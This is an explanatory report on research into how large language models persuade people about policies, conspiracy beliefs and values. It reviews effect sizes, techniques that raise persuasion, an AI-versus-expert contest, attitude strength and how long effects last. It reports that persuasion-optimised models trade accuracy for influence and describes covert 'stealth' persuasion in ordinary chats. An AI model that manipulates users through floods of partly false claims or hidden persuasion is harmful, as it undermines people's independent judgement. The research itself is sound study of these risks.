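# Which human commitments resist persuasion by AI and which give way easily

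## How AI persuasion is measured and how large its effects are

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think, favour or do. Most of the research uses large language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text and can converse in writing on almost any subject. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments in which these models argue with members of the public about taxes, immigration, conspiracy theories and moral questions. The models usually shift people's answers, though some answers move far more than others. Older psychological theories attribute resistance to the strength of an attitude, group identity, moral conviction, the bond between partners, or inoculation (practice against a weak form of an attack). Each theory can be used to predict where AI persuasion should succeed or fail.

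Testing those forecasts takes some care because "persuasion" can refer to four different outcomes: whether people change a survey answer minutes after a chat, whether they still give the new answer months later, whether they act on it, and whether they would have the conversation at all outside an experiment. Most published figures, including the largest, measure the first.

### Beliefs, attitudes and commitments

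A belief is something a person takes to be true. An attitude is an overall judgment for or against a person, policy, group or thing. A commitment is a belief, attitude, value or bond that a person intends to keep and that guides what they do.

Suppose Anna lives in a city that plans to charge drivers for entering the centre. She favours the charge, partly because she believes it will cut traffic. She has voted for the same party for twenty years, she holds that nobody should ever break a promise, and she is married to Tom. The party, the rule and the marriage are commitments because Anna means to keep them and they shape how she lives. Her favourable attitude to the charge may not be a commitment. It is only an attitude if reading a good newspaper article could change her mind, but it has become a commitment if she spends her weekends campaigning for the charge.

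Persuasion means changing Anna's mind by giving her reasons or information that she can inspect and reject, while manipulation works by deceiving her or bypassing her judgement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws a similar distinction and notes that people often conflate the two. A chatbot persuades Anna if it shows her traffic counts from other cities, but manipulates her if it invents the counts or poses as a neighbour whose shop failed. The two are harder to separate in real conversations, since a model instructed to persuade tends to mix true claims with false ones.

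### The standard experiment

Most of the studies follow one plan. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used it on a very large scale with British adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. If Anna joined such a study, she would first rate from 0 to 100 how much she agreed with a statement about the congestion charge. Software would then randomly assign her to a treatment or control group. In the treatment group, she would chat for two to ten turns with a model instructed to win her over to one side; the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. In the control group, she would have no persuasive conversation. Both groups would then rate the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between their average second ratings. Some studies also test whether the effect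 lasts. In this one, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later.

Studies differ in their control groups and in the outcomes they measure. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which concerns conspiracy beliefs, control participants chatted with a model about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system, so that both groups spent time typing to a machine. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) sorts outcomes into attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and identifies studies that asked only how effective a message seemed. Perceived effectiveness is a weak measure of persuasion because a person can find a message impressive and keep their view.

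### Percentage points and standard deviations

Researchers report the effect in either percentage points (pp) or standard deviations (SD). In an invented example, average support for the charge after the chats is 62 in the treatment group and 50 in the control group, so the effect is 12 pp. The SD measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If it is 30, the same effect is 12 ÷ 30 = 0.4 SD. Using SDs lets researchers compare a study that used a 0–100 scale with one that used a five-point scale.

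An effect size in standard deviations (SDs) depends on how much the initial ratings in the sample vary. Costello and colleagues analysed only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or above, which narrowed the SD of initial ratings to about 15 points. A drop of about 13 points relative to the control group was therefore 0.88 SD. In a sample with an SD of 30, the same drop would be 0.44 SD. A reader who saw only the two SD figures might conclude that conspiracy believers are twice as easy to persuade.

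Percentage points can refer to points on a scale or to a share of people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured the share of Americans who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. A chat with a model raised that share by about 20 points, and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by about 13.5. The 20-point increase does not mean these chats were twice as powerful as a chat that moves people 10 points along a scale, because someone who goes from just below the midpoint to just above it counts as a new supporter but barely changes the scale average.

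### Two traps

The first trap is regression to the mean. Any single rating contains some noise: Anna's mood, a misread word, a slip of the slider. The reliability of a measure is the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and the rest is noise. Among people with very high scores, more than the usual number had noise pushing them upwards, and the noise will not repeat itself exactly. If the average and spread of the whole group stay the same, the expected second score is

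group mean + reliability × (first score − group mean).

With a group mean of 50 and a reliability of 0.8, people who first score 90 should score 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 82 on a retest, even if no one has tried to persuade them. People who start at 10 should likewise rise to 18. A study that selects strong supporters, has a chatbot talk to them and reports the drop would therefore attribute to the chatbot 8 points that would have been lost anyway.

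How much this matters in practice seems to depend on the time between ratings. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a small experiment in which control participants who started high on the scale did not move detectably within five minutes, but had drifted down by a follow-up more than two weeks later. After five minutes, people probably still remember their first answer. Costello and colleagues likewise found that, over a single session, ratings fell by only 1.4 points in the control group, compared with 14.6 in the group that discussed its conspiracy theory with the model.

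A second problem is that the rating scale limits how far people can move. If Anna rates her trust in Tom at 95 out of 100, an argument in his favour can raise it by at most 5 points, so she would seem almost immovable in a study of such arguments. An argument against him could lower it by up to 95. A small effect among people who already agree is therefore little evidence that they resist persuasion, and a large effect among people who disagree is weaker evidence than it appears that their views give way easily. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues chose policies with moderate public support for one set of ten issues. The problem affects any comparison of people with different starting points, and strongly committed people often start near an end of the scale.

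A control group accounts for regression to the mean, because random assignment spreads people who scored high by chance roughly evenly across both groups, so their scores fall back by similar amounts. It also accounts for the day's news and the effect of answering the same question twice. It does not give people who start near the top of the scale more room to move up, make paid volunteers resemble people who would never sign up, or prevent bias when people drop out of the groups at different rates. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, 5.1 per cent left during the full dialogue and 0.8 per cent left when they received a single message. When the researchers counted every dropout as unmoved, the effect of the dialogue was still 12.5 points.

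Every comparison between kinds of commitment is also limited because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot, but not to hold a moral conviction or be married. Suppose a chatbot changes participants' views of a congestion charge but not their views of keeping promises. Random assignment shows that the chatbot caused the change, but not that people resisted on promises because the issue is moral. The two views may also differ in how long people have held them, how important they are to them, and how often they have had to defend them.

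### How much a conversation moves people

The baseline estimate comes from the levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 76,977 people across three experiments talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 British political issues. The estimated persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points on average, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's side. Chatting with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message from it, and the difference was 3.6 points for the larger GPT-4.5.

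The "levers" are what a developer or a campaign could change to make a model more persuasive. One is scale, the amount of computing power used in a model's initial training. Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves. For one kind of post-training, the researchers built a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. The system drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. Prompting means the instructions the model receives, and personalisation means giving it information about the person it is talking to.

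| Change | Gain (pp) | Effect without it (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer developer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, against a plain order to persuade | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times the computing power | 1.59 | 10.6 |
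| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The bottom row is surprising because much public worry has centred on messages tailored to a voter's psychological profile. The team tried three ways of personalising, including training on each participant's age, gender, party and stated reasons, and none added more than one point. Two techniques that are well regarded among human campaigners did worse than simply telling the model to persuade: moral reframing, which restates a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal stories. The reward model, however, made a small open-source model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

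The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. An automated checker, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 per cent under other prompts to 62 per cent under the facts-and-evidence prompt. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining all the persuasive methods would raise the effect to 15.9 pp on average and 26.1 pp among opponents, with 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate. The falsehoods look like a by-product, since telling one model outright to make things up produced more false claims but no detectable gain in persuasion.

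All these averages come from one research programme, and results from other research vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons between models and human persuaders from seven studies that had appeared by May 2025, and found an average difference of 0.02 SD. But sampling chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between the comparisons, so the near-zero average mixes cases where the model did better with cases where it did worse. The studies ranged from single messages by GPT-3 to full conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven studies are too few to tell which of their differences affected the results.

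### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, has since compared models with human persuaders directly. It paired members of the British public in real time with either a model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The topics were ten policy proposals, and participants rated each one before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Control participants chatted with a model about something non-political. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from 2025 and early 2026, all given the facts-and-evidence prompt.

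The researchers sought out strong human opponents. Besides 132 ordinary Prolific workers, they recruited 87 people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which policy positions everyone would argue and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The tournament winners, canvassers and debaters all competed for a top prize of £1,000.

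| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual human in the first two experiments scored above the AI average. Among people who began on the opposing side, 48 per cent of those who talked with a model ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. People's initial ratings probably affected some of these results. AI's lead was 8.7 points among people whose initial ratings were low and 3.7 among those whose ratings were high, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who already agreed had less room to change.

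The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and restricting the AI. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one percentage point, which is within the range of chance. An unrestricted model wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI lost 4.2 points and no longer had a measurable lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.6).

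These results are strong, but they cover a narrow situation in which paid strangers discuss a topic they did not pick, by text and with no one else in the conversation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts the results but still places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional, mainly because so little influence of this size is visible in the world. This view has some support, since most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also found little effect in a field experiment. The contest did go beyond attitudes in one further experiment, on charitable donations.

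### Does persuasion follow the number of claims?

The leading explanation for these effects is that models make many checkable factual claims, more than a human could type in the same time. In the levers study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 pp more persuasion, and prompts and training that raised the number of claims tended to raise the persuasive effect too. In the contest with humans, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 to about 12. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much. After adjusting for the number of claims, there was no clear difference in effect between human and AI persuaders.

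The accuracy of the claims had little to do with how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually had. This makes persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. Anna could in principle check each of 37 claims and reject the false ones, but she won't do that in nine or fourteen minutes.

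Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why the number of claims should matter. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one point Anna cares about, or she might take the list's length as a sign of a strong case. Each extra claim also seems to add less as the list grows. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim, a little over half the rate in the levers study.

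Two sets of experiments complicate the account. Chen and colleagues gave the same facts-and-evidence prompt to seven models from 2025, with 19,145 American participants and two issues, and found no overall benefit. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT much less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points when simply told to persuade, and by 11 with the prompt. Conversations with more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Newer models may already supply plenty of facts without being asked. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) counted 2.9 times as many claims per message as the levers study had, using the same persuasion prompt and probably a newer model. That might explain why the prompt no longer helps, but not why it would nearly halve GPT-5's effect, and nobody seems to have a good answer to that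 yet. Chen and colleagues did not count claims, so their result is stronger evidence against the prompt's usefulness than against the persuasiveness of factual claims.

In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the usual dialogue lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points, while a model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by 3.8. Chen and colleagues object to this kind of test because forbidding facts may simply make a model worse at everything. That objection applies less to a second variation, in which telling the model to be brief halved its words and cut its claims by a third, from about 26 to 18. At 0.30 pp per claim, the effect should have fallen by about 2.5 points, but the estimate was a rise of 2.7, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.5 to a rise of 6.9. The gentler slope from the contest with humans would predict a fall of 1.4, which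 is just inside that range. So having relevant facts matters a good deal, at least for conspiracy beliefs, but the evidence that more facts are always better is weaker than the 89 per cent figure suggests, because that figure describes 13 group averages and the groups differed in much besides their claims.

If AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, the commitments most exposed to it should be the ones that rest on facts. Anna's support for the congestion charge rests on beliefs about traffic, air quality and shop takings, and a model can produce plenty of material on all three. Her loyalty to her party rests partly on its record in office and partly on who her friends are. Her rule about promises hardly depends on any statistic. Her marriage depends on facts such as whether Tom is honest with her, but a chatbot can't know these unless she tells it.

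That ordering is a prediction. The experiments on policy cannot confirm it, because policies are also the subjects many people have thought about least. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Anna might change her view of the charge because it rests on facts, or because she has never held it very firmly.

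## Strong and weak attitudes

Attitude strength is psychologists' term for how firmly a person holds a view. The usual definition, from Petty and Krosnick's *Attitude Strength* (1995), is that a strong attitude persists over time, resists attack, and influences both how the person thinks about related matters and what the person does.

All four marks of a strong attitude are consequences of its strength, which makes the idea easy to misuse. If a chatbot fails to change Anna's view of the congestion charge, saying that her view was strong doesn't explain why, because resisting attack is part of what "strong" means. To predict who will resist, researchers need something they can measure before the conversation starts.

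### Signs of strength

Strong attitudes tend to be high in importance (how much a person cares about the issue), certainty (how sure they feel), knowledge (how much they know about it), accessibility (how quickly the attitude comes to mind) and extremity (how far the attitude lies from the midpoint of the scale). They tend to be low in ambivalence, which is a mixture of good and bad reactions to the same thing.

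Researchers can measure several of these properties either by asking people or by observing them. The review article *Attitude Strength* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023), which has the same main title as the book, gives examples of both.

| Property | What people report | What researchers observe |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | How sure they feel | How quickly they pair the topic with words like "sure" rather than "doubtful" |
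| Knowledge | How much they think they know | How much they can list |
| Accessibility | How quickly they think the view comes to mind | How fast they respond in a timed test |
| Ambivalence | How conflicted they feel | How many good and bad reactions they have |

The two kinds of measure sometimes agree only weakly, and what people report about their attitudes can matter even when no observable difference supports it. In an experiment that Petty and colleagues describe, college students read strong arguments for a new university internet policy and then took either an easy or a very hard quiz about the arguments. The researchers told all the students that their score showed how much they had thought about the arguments. The quiz did not change what the students thought of the policy, but those who did well believed they had thought harder, felt more certain of their view and were more willing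 to act on it.

Nobody has managed to reduce the properties to a single quantity. Petty and Krosnick's book treated them as distinct, and Petty and colleagues still think that is right almost thirty years later. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) go further and argue that "attitude strength" is only an umbrella term for several outcomes with different causes and psychological processes. If they are right, a good argument could change someone's attitude, and the old attitude could still return a few months later.

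Extremity is the property that can most easily occur without the others. Suppose Anna's neighbour Ben moved to the city last month and has no car. A colleague told him that the congestion charge was a cash grab, and he has not thought about it since. In a survey, he rates it 5 out of 100. Carla drives a taxi, has read the council's plans and has argued about the charge with passengers for a year. She rates it 30. Ben's view is more extreme, but he is unsure of it, cares little about the issue and knows almost nothing about it, so a good argument would probably move him further than Carla. This matters for AI persuasion because every experiment with a rating scale records extremity automatically, while measuring certainty and importance requires extra questions.

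### How people resist

People can resist a message by counterarguing, which means raising objections as they receive it. Petty and colleagues explain that knowledge gives people the ability to do this and certainty gives them the motivation. If a chatbot tells Carla that a similar charge cut traffic in another city, she can reply that the other city built tram lines first, whereas Ben has no such reply. A chatbot's long, instant messages also leave both of them less opportunity to object, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest when discussing their contest between AI and human persuaders. Slowing the AI down removed its lead, but also reduced the number of claims it made, so the result can't show that counterarguing was the reason.

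People can also avoid the message. Those who feel certain often do not process arguments at all, presumably because they think they have little to learn. Experiments remove much of this defence because participants have already agreed to a paid conversation, and some studies set a minimum length. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) required at least ten minutes and five messages from people who debated with a chatbot. At home, Carla might close the window after one line. Experiments therefore probably overstate AI's influence most for people with the strongest views.

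A third defence is to discount the source. Ben might dismiss an argument from the council because the council wants his money. Participants in the contest with human persuaders did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so they had little chance to discount the AI for being an AI. Distrust of machines may not help much anyway, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But a label gives people no particular reason for suspicion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants given the strongest warning were told which side the AI had been instructed to win them over to, which is much closer to Ben's reason for distrusting the council.

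An attitude may also resist change because much else depends on it. If Carla came to favour the charge, she might have to revise her opinion of the council and her plans for her business, and go back on a year of remarks to passengers. *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* (1995) reports that strong attachment to a position went with selective judgement of evidence and a more polarised attitude. Close links to the self, values and knowledge went with more searching for information and less one-sided thinking about it, though memory was still selective. So someone like Carla may be willing to discuss the charge and still be hard to persuade, whereas a person who is merely attached to opposing it may not listen.

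Strong attitudes can still be changed. Petty and colleagues review evidence that some techniques work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones, usually because the message matches what the attitude is based on. For example, attitudes based on emotion tend to be stronger than those based on reasons, but an emotional message can change them more. A language model could in principle match its messages to each person's attitudes in this way. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the personalised models information about how confident each participant was in their attitude and how important the issue was to them, but personalisation still added very little. This is weak evidence against matching, because the models may not have used the information well.

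### A Bayesian model

A simple formula shows why strength should matter and by how much. Bayesian updating is a rule for combining an existing view (the prior) with new evidence, giving more weight to whichever is more certain:

shift = (message − prior) × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + message variance).

The message is the rating the evidence points to. Variance is the square of the SD, and here it measures one person's uncertainty rather than the spread of answers across a group. The prior variance is large when the person is very unsure, and the message variance is large when the person considers the message unreliable.

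Suppose Ben and Carla both rate the charge at 20, so a survey would record the same opinion for both. They then hear a message that points to 80, with a message SD of 20. Ben is very unsure, so his prior SD is also 20. He shifts by 60 × 400 ÷ (400 + 400) = 30 points and ends at 50. Carla's prior SD is 5, so she shifts by 60 × 25 ÷ (25 + 400), or about 3.5 points.

The formula may also explain why a long list of claims could work. If Carla treats each claim as separate evidence, tripling the number of claims cuts the message variance to a third. If a message with 12 claims has an SD of 20, raising the number to 37, as happened when the AI in the contest with humans ran at full speed, would increase Ben's shift from 30 points to 45 and Carla's from 3.5 to almost 10. Ben still moves much further, but Carla's shift grows by a larger factor, so an AI's volume of claims might matter most, in relative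 terms, against strong attitudes. Carla would be wrong to treat the claims as separate evidence, though, because they all come from one chatbot with one aim.

Hackenburg and colleagues connect their results in the levers study to an "informational (quasi-Bayesian) mechanism" from research on elections, where voters were easier to persuade when given information about candidates they knew less about. "Quasi" is a sensible qualification because people don't calculate probabilities during a chat, and Bayes' rule doesn't account for people who ignore the information.

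The formula predicts that, among people who start at the same point on the scale, AI will move those who are certain and well informed less than those who are not. Once researchers control for certainty, the extremity of a person's view should predict little about how far it moves. The formula never produces a shift away from the message, so it would be wrong if people regularly hardened their views when a chatbot disagreed with them.

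### Tests on policy opinions

In the levers study, people who initially disagreed with the model moved further than the average participant. This isn't evidence that they held their views more weakly or that people don't defend their opinions, because the formula predicts a larger shift even if opponents are just as certain as everyone else. Its first term is the distance between the message and the prior, and someone at 20 is further from 80 than someone at 60. Opponents also have more room to move on the scale.

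*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) gives a better idea of how the distance between people's starting opinions and a model's position affects persuasion in spoken conversations. In the control group, which talked to no model, opinions before and after correlated at 0.94, so they were very stable. One model took the position that things had not gone "far enough", and it moved people about 2.5 points more for every 10 points further from its side they began. If certainty does not vary with position, the formula implies that listeners gave the message about a quarter of the weight and their prior three quarters. (Ben gave the message half the weight, and Carla about one seventeenth.) The corresponding figure was 1.2 points for a model that had no instruction to persuade, and 0.6 for a model that took the "too far" side, which is within the range of chance. The average participant therefore seems to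 lie between Ben and Carla, but these averages do not show which participants were more like Ben and which were more like Carla.

The most dramatic subgroup result comes from the contest with human persuaders, in which 48 per cent of the initial opponents who talked with an AI ended up on its side. This is good evidence that AI converts more opponents than human persuaders do, but poor evidence about strong attitudes, because many of those who switched may have started near the midpoint. If every opponent moved by 15.2 points, the average for opponents in the levers study, only those who began above about 35 would cross the midpoint, and Ben, who began at 5, would reach only about 20.

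The same study found that AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. But the lead is the difference between two persuaders' effects, so a smaller lead doesn't show that well-informed people resist AI better. Suppose an AI moves everyone by 14 points, whatever they know, and human persuaders move uninformed people by 7 points and informed people by 8.6. AI's lead would then fall from 7.0 to 5.4 points, as it did in the study, even though knowledge gave no protection against AI. The same problem applies to participants' initial position, the only other one of the 14 listener characteristics tested that reliably changed the lead. The lead was statistically clear in 45 of 49 subgroups, so AI's advantage over people is very general.

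*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tests the role of extremity directly, reporting how the effect on support for a universal basic income varied with people's distance from the midpoint. When the chatbot slipped its arguments into ordinary conversations, distance made no difference. When it argued openly, the effect was if anything smaller among people further from the midpoint, but this depended on how the researchers set up the analysis, which they had not planned in advance. Being on one side did not guarantee resistance either. Supporters of a basic income moved more when the chatbot openly argued against it (0.42 SD) than opponents did when it argued in favour (0.22 SD).

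That result fits the view that extremity is a poor measure of strength, but two things limit what it can prove. First, the researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans were likely to have settled views on it, so many of the people near the ends of the scale may have resembled Ben. Second, people further from a message have more room to move towards it, but greater certainty can cancel this out. In the formula, a person at 20 with a prior SD of 20 moves 30 points towards a message at 80. A person at 5 is 15 points further away, but with a prior SD of 16 they also move about 30 points. Extreme people could therefore well be slightly more certain, and so more resistant, without any sign of this in the averages.

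Another experiment points the other way. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from political values. Moderate participants who were open to others' arguments seemed more convinced, while people with more extreme views could become entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. If their ratings had moved away from the chatbot's side, the result would be hard for the Bayesian account to explain. However, the finding comes from a qualitative reading of the conversations, and the researchers present it as a prediction for others to test. People often defend a view hardest while doubting it, so what they write during an argument may not reflect what they think afterwards.

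Jiang and colleagues also report that people barely changed their minds. Their participants debated one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS, with a version of GPT-4o that took the opposite side. Opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points in either direction on a five-point scale, compared with 0.75 in the control group. But people in the control group read a statement against their own view and could search the web, so they were exposed to persuasion too. With just over 80 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a slightly smaller change than the control group's to one about half a point larger. The chatbot's own position also moved by an average of 1.19 points, mostly towards the person it was supposed to be debating, so it's hard to conclude that people resisted its arguments.

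The main studies differ in what they measured beforehand and in how they used it:

| Study | Measured before the conversation | Effects compared by |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, levers study | Position, confidence, importance, political knowledge | Agreement or disagreement with the model |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with humans | Position, knowledge of the issue, other characteristics | Position and knowledge, for AI's lead over humans |
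| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | Position | Side and distance from the midpoint |

The main results of the three studies don't cover accessibility or ambivalence. The oddest gap is in the levers study, where the team asked tens of thousands of people about confidence and importance but used the answers to personalise the models. Comparing confident and unconfident people who gave the same initial rating would be the best available test of attitude strength, and the data already exist. Until someone publishes that comparison, the claim that strong policy attitudes resist AI rests mainly on older research about other kinds of persuasion.

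### Do the new opinions last?

If an AI gives Ben a strong new attitude, we would also expect him to still hold it months after the conversation. Researchers have now followed up with participants after delays of three weeks to ten months.

| What people did | Delay | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with GPT-4o, first set of issues | 1 month | 8.8 pp | 3.2 pp | 36% |
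| Talked with GPT-4o, wider set of issues | 1 month | 9.0 pp | 3.8 pp | 42% |
| Read a 200-word message by GPT-4o | 1 month | 6.1 pp | 3.0 pp | 50% |
| Discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it | 3 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD | 60% |
| Talked with an AI in the contest with humans | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Talked with a human in the same contest | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

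The top three rows come from the levers study. Surprisingly, a month later, talking with GPT-4o had almost the same effect as reading its message. The later estimate for the message is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 4.5 points, so the conversation may have kept some advantage. Still, the extra persuasion from talking rather than reading seems to have faded fastest. The social media result comes from a side experiment in the basic-income project, in which the comparison group's chatbot gave a balanced view.

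Results were similar over a few weeks for immigration, an issue on which more people have firm opinions. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 participants. Conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a detectable effect after five weeks, as did a traditional form of human persuasion. There was no clear difference between the two, either initially or after five weeks.

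Much less of AI's effect lasted in the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had taken part in the contest with human persuaders, and 2,782 people rated their policy issues again, after a median of ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate group, the AI had persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity. When they received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the human canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

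The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly, leaving a small part that is fairly durable. If people kept 40 per cent of the effect after one month and continued to lose it at the same rate, they would keep only 1 per cent after five months. In the contest, 14 per cent remained after five months or more. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

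The Bayesian formula can explain why persuasion fades even when nothing is forgotten. After his chat, Ben's view is the average of his old opinion at 20 and the message at 80, weighted equally. Every later article or conversation of the same reliability adds another item to the average. If eleven of them point to 20, his average falls from 50 to 24.6, which leaves 15 per cent of the original shift. Later messages need not oppose the chatbot to have this effect, because any new information reduces the chat's share of the total weight. Carla's prior is worth 16 such messages, so the same eleven would leave her with about 2.1 points of her 3.5-point shift, or 61 per cent. People with strong attitudes should therefore change less but keep a larger share of any change. A follow-up that recorded certainty at the start could test this.

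The later decline does not mean the original effects were an illusion. Participants might have clicked carelessly or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that neither habit would easily produce a difference many months later. This argument is persuasive for the 1.9 points that remained, but less so for the 11 that disappeared, some of which could have been politeness. A wish to please also doesn't easily explain why AI did better than humans, since participants did not know which they were talking to.

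Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect AI's effects to fade faster than those of human persuaders. Attitudes that people change without much thought tend not to last, and AI's long, rapid messages leave little time for thought. They found no sign of this, as AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as humans did. But the estimate for humans ranges from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so they may have kept anywhere from none to about a quarter of their effect. The researchers also had not preregistered the follow-up, although people returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human.

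Judged by persistence, AI mostly produces weak attitudes, and so do skilled humans. The attitudes people held beforehand are harder to classify. Many changed within fifteen minutes, which is low resistance, but most of the change had disappeared within a year. People may have returned to their own earlier opinions. That would fit the argument of Eaton and colleagues that resistance and persistence are separate outcomes, and it would mean that policy opinions depend on things a conversation about facts does not change, perhaps a person's party, friends or general outlook. Alternatively, the opinions may have been weak all along, and months of news outweighed the chatbot's influence. The average effect looks the same in both cases. Individual ratings could distinguish them, because people with strong opinions would return to their own starting points, while people with weak ones would end up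 wherever the news had moved them.

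## Beliefs tied to party and group identity

A person's party may prevent a chatbot from changing their opinion, or may reverse the change afterward. One influential theory predicts that party will prevent the change, because people defend some beliefs based on who else holds them. Even a long list of good facts should then do little to persuade them. Researchers have tested this prediction with chatbots that campaigned for real candidates in three national elections.

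### How a belief becomes a badge

Most beliefs about policy start out with no social meaning. When the council first proposes the congestion charge, nobody can guess Anna's politics from her view of it. Then her party's leader campaigns for the charge and the rival party campaigns against it. Neighbours can now infer how Anna votes from what she says about traffic, and if she remarks at dinner that the first traffic counts look disappointing, her friends may think she is being disloyal. Her belief has become identity-linked, which means that it marks her as a member of a group and that giving it up would hurt her standing in it.

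A belief tied to group identity may not be strong in the other ways psychologists measure. Anna may know little about the charge and seldom think about it, yet be reluctant to break with her friends over it.

### Identity-protective cognition

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, developed the best-known account of how people reason about such beliefs, notably in *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection* (2013). He calls it identity-protective cognition. The argument has three premises:

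1. Dissent costs a person standing in the group. If Anna turns against the charge, she may lose the trust of people she depends on.
2. Being right about policy gains one person almost nothing. Anna's vote will not decide the matter, and she will sit in the same traffic whether her belief is true or false.
3. People's reasoning responds to these stakes, mostly without their noticing.

Anna will therefore accept evidence that suits her party and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't. This is sensible for her, but a city full of people who think this way may choose bad policies.

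Kahan also concluded that people who reason well should be better at protecting their identity. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave Americans a table of results that was easy to misread because the raw counts suggested one answer and the percentages suggested the opposite. People who were good with numbers tended to read the table correctly when it described a skin cream. When the same figures described a ban on carrying concealed handguns, their skill helped mainly if the correct answer suited their politics.

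The theory depends mostly on the third premise. Even if Anna would suffer for dissenting and gain nothing from being accurate, she could doubt the charge in private and keep quiet at dinner. A defender of the theory can answer that people find it hard to fake a belief for years, so sincerely agreeing with the group is the safer habit.

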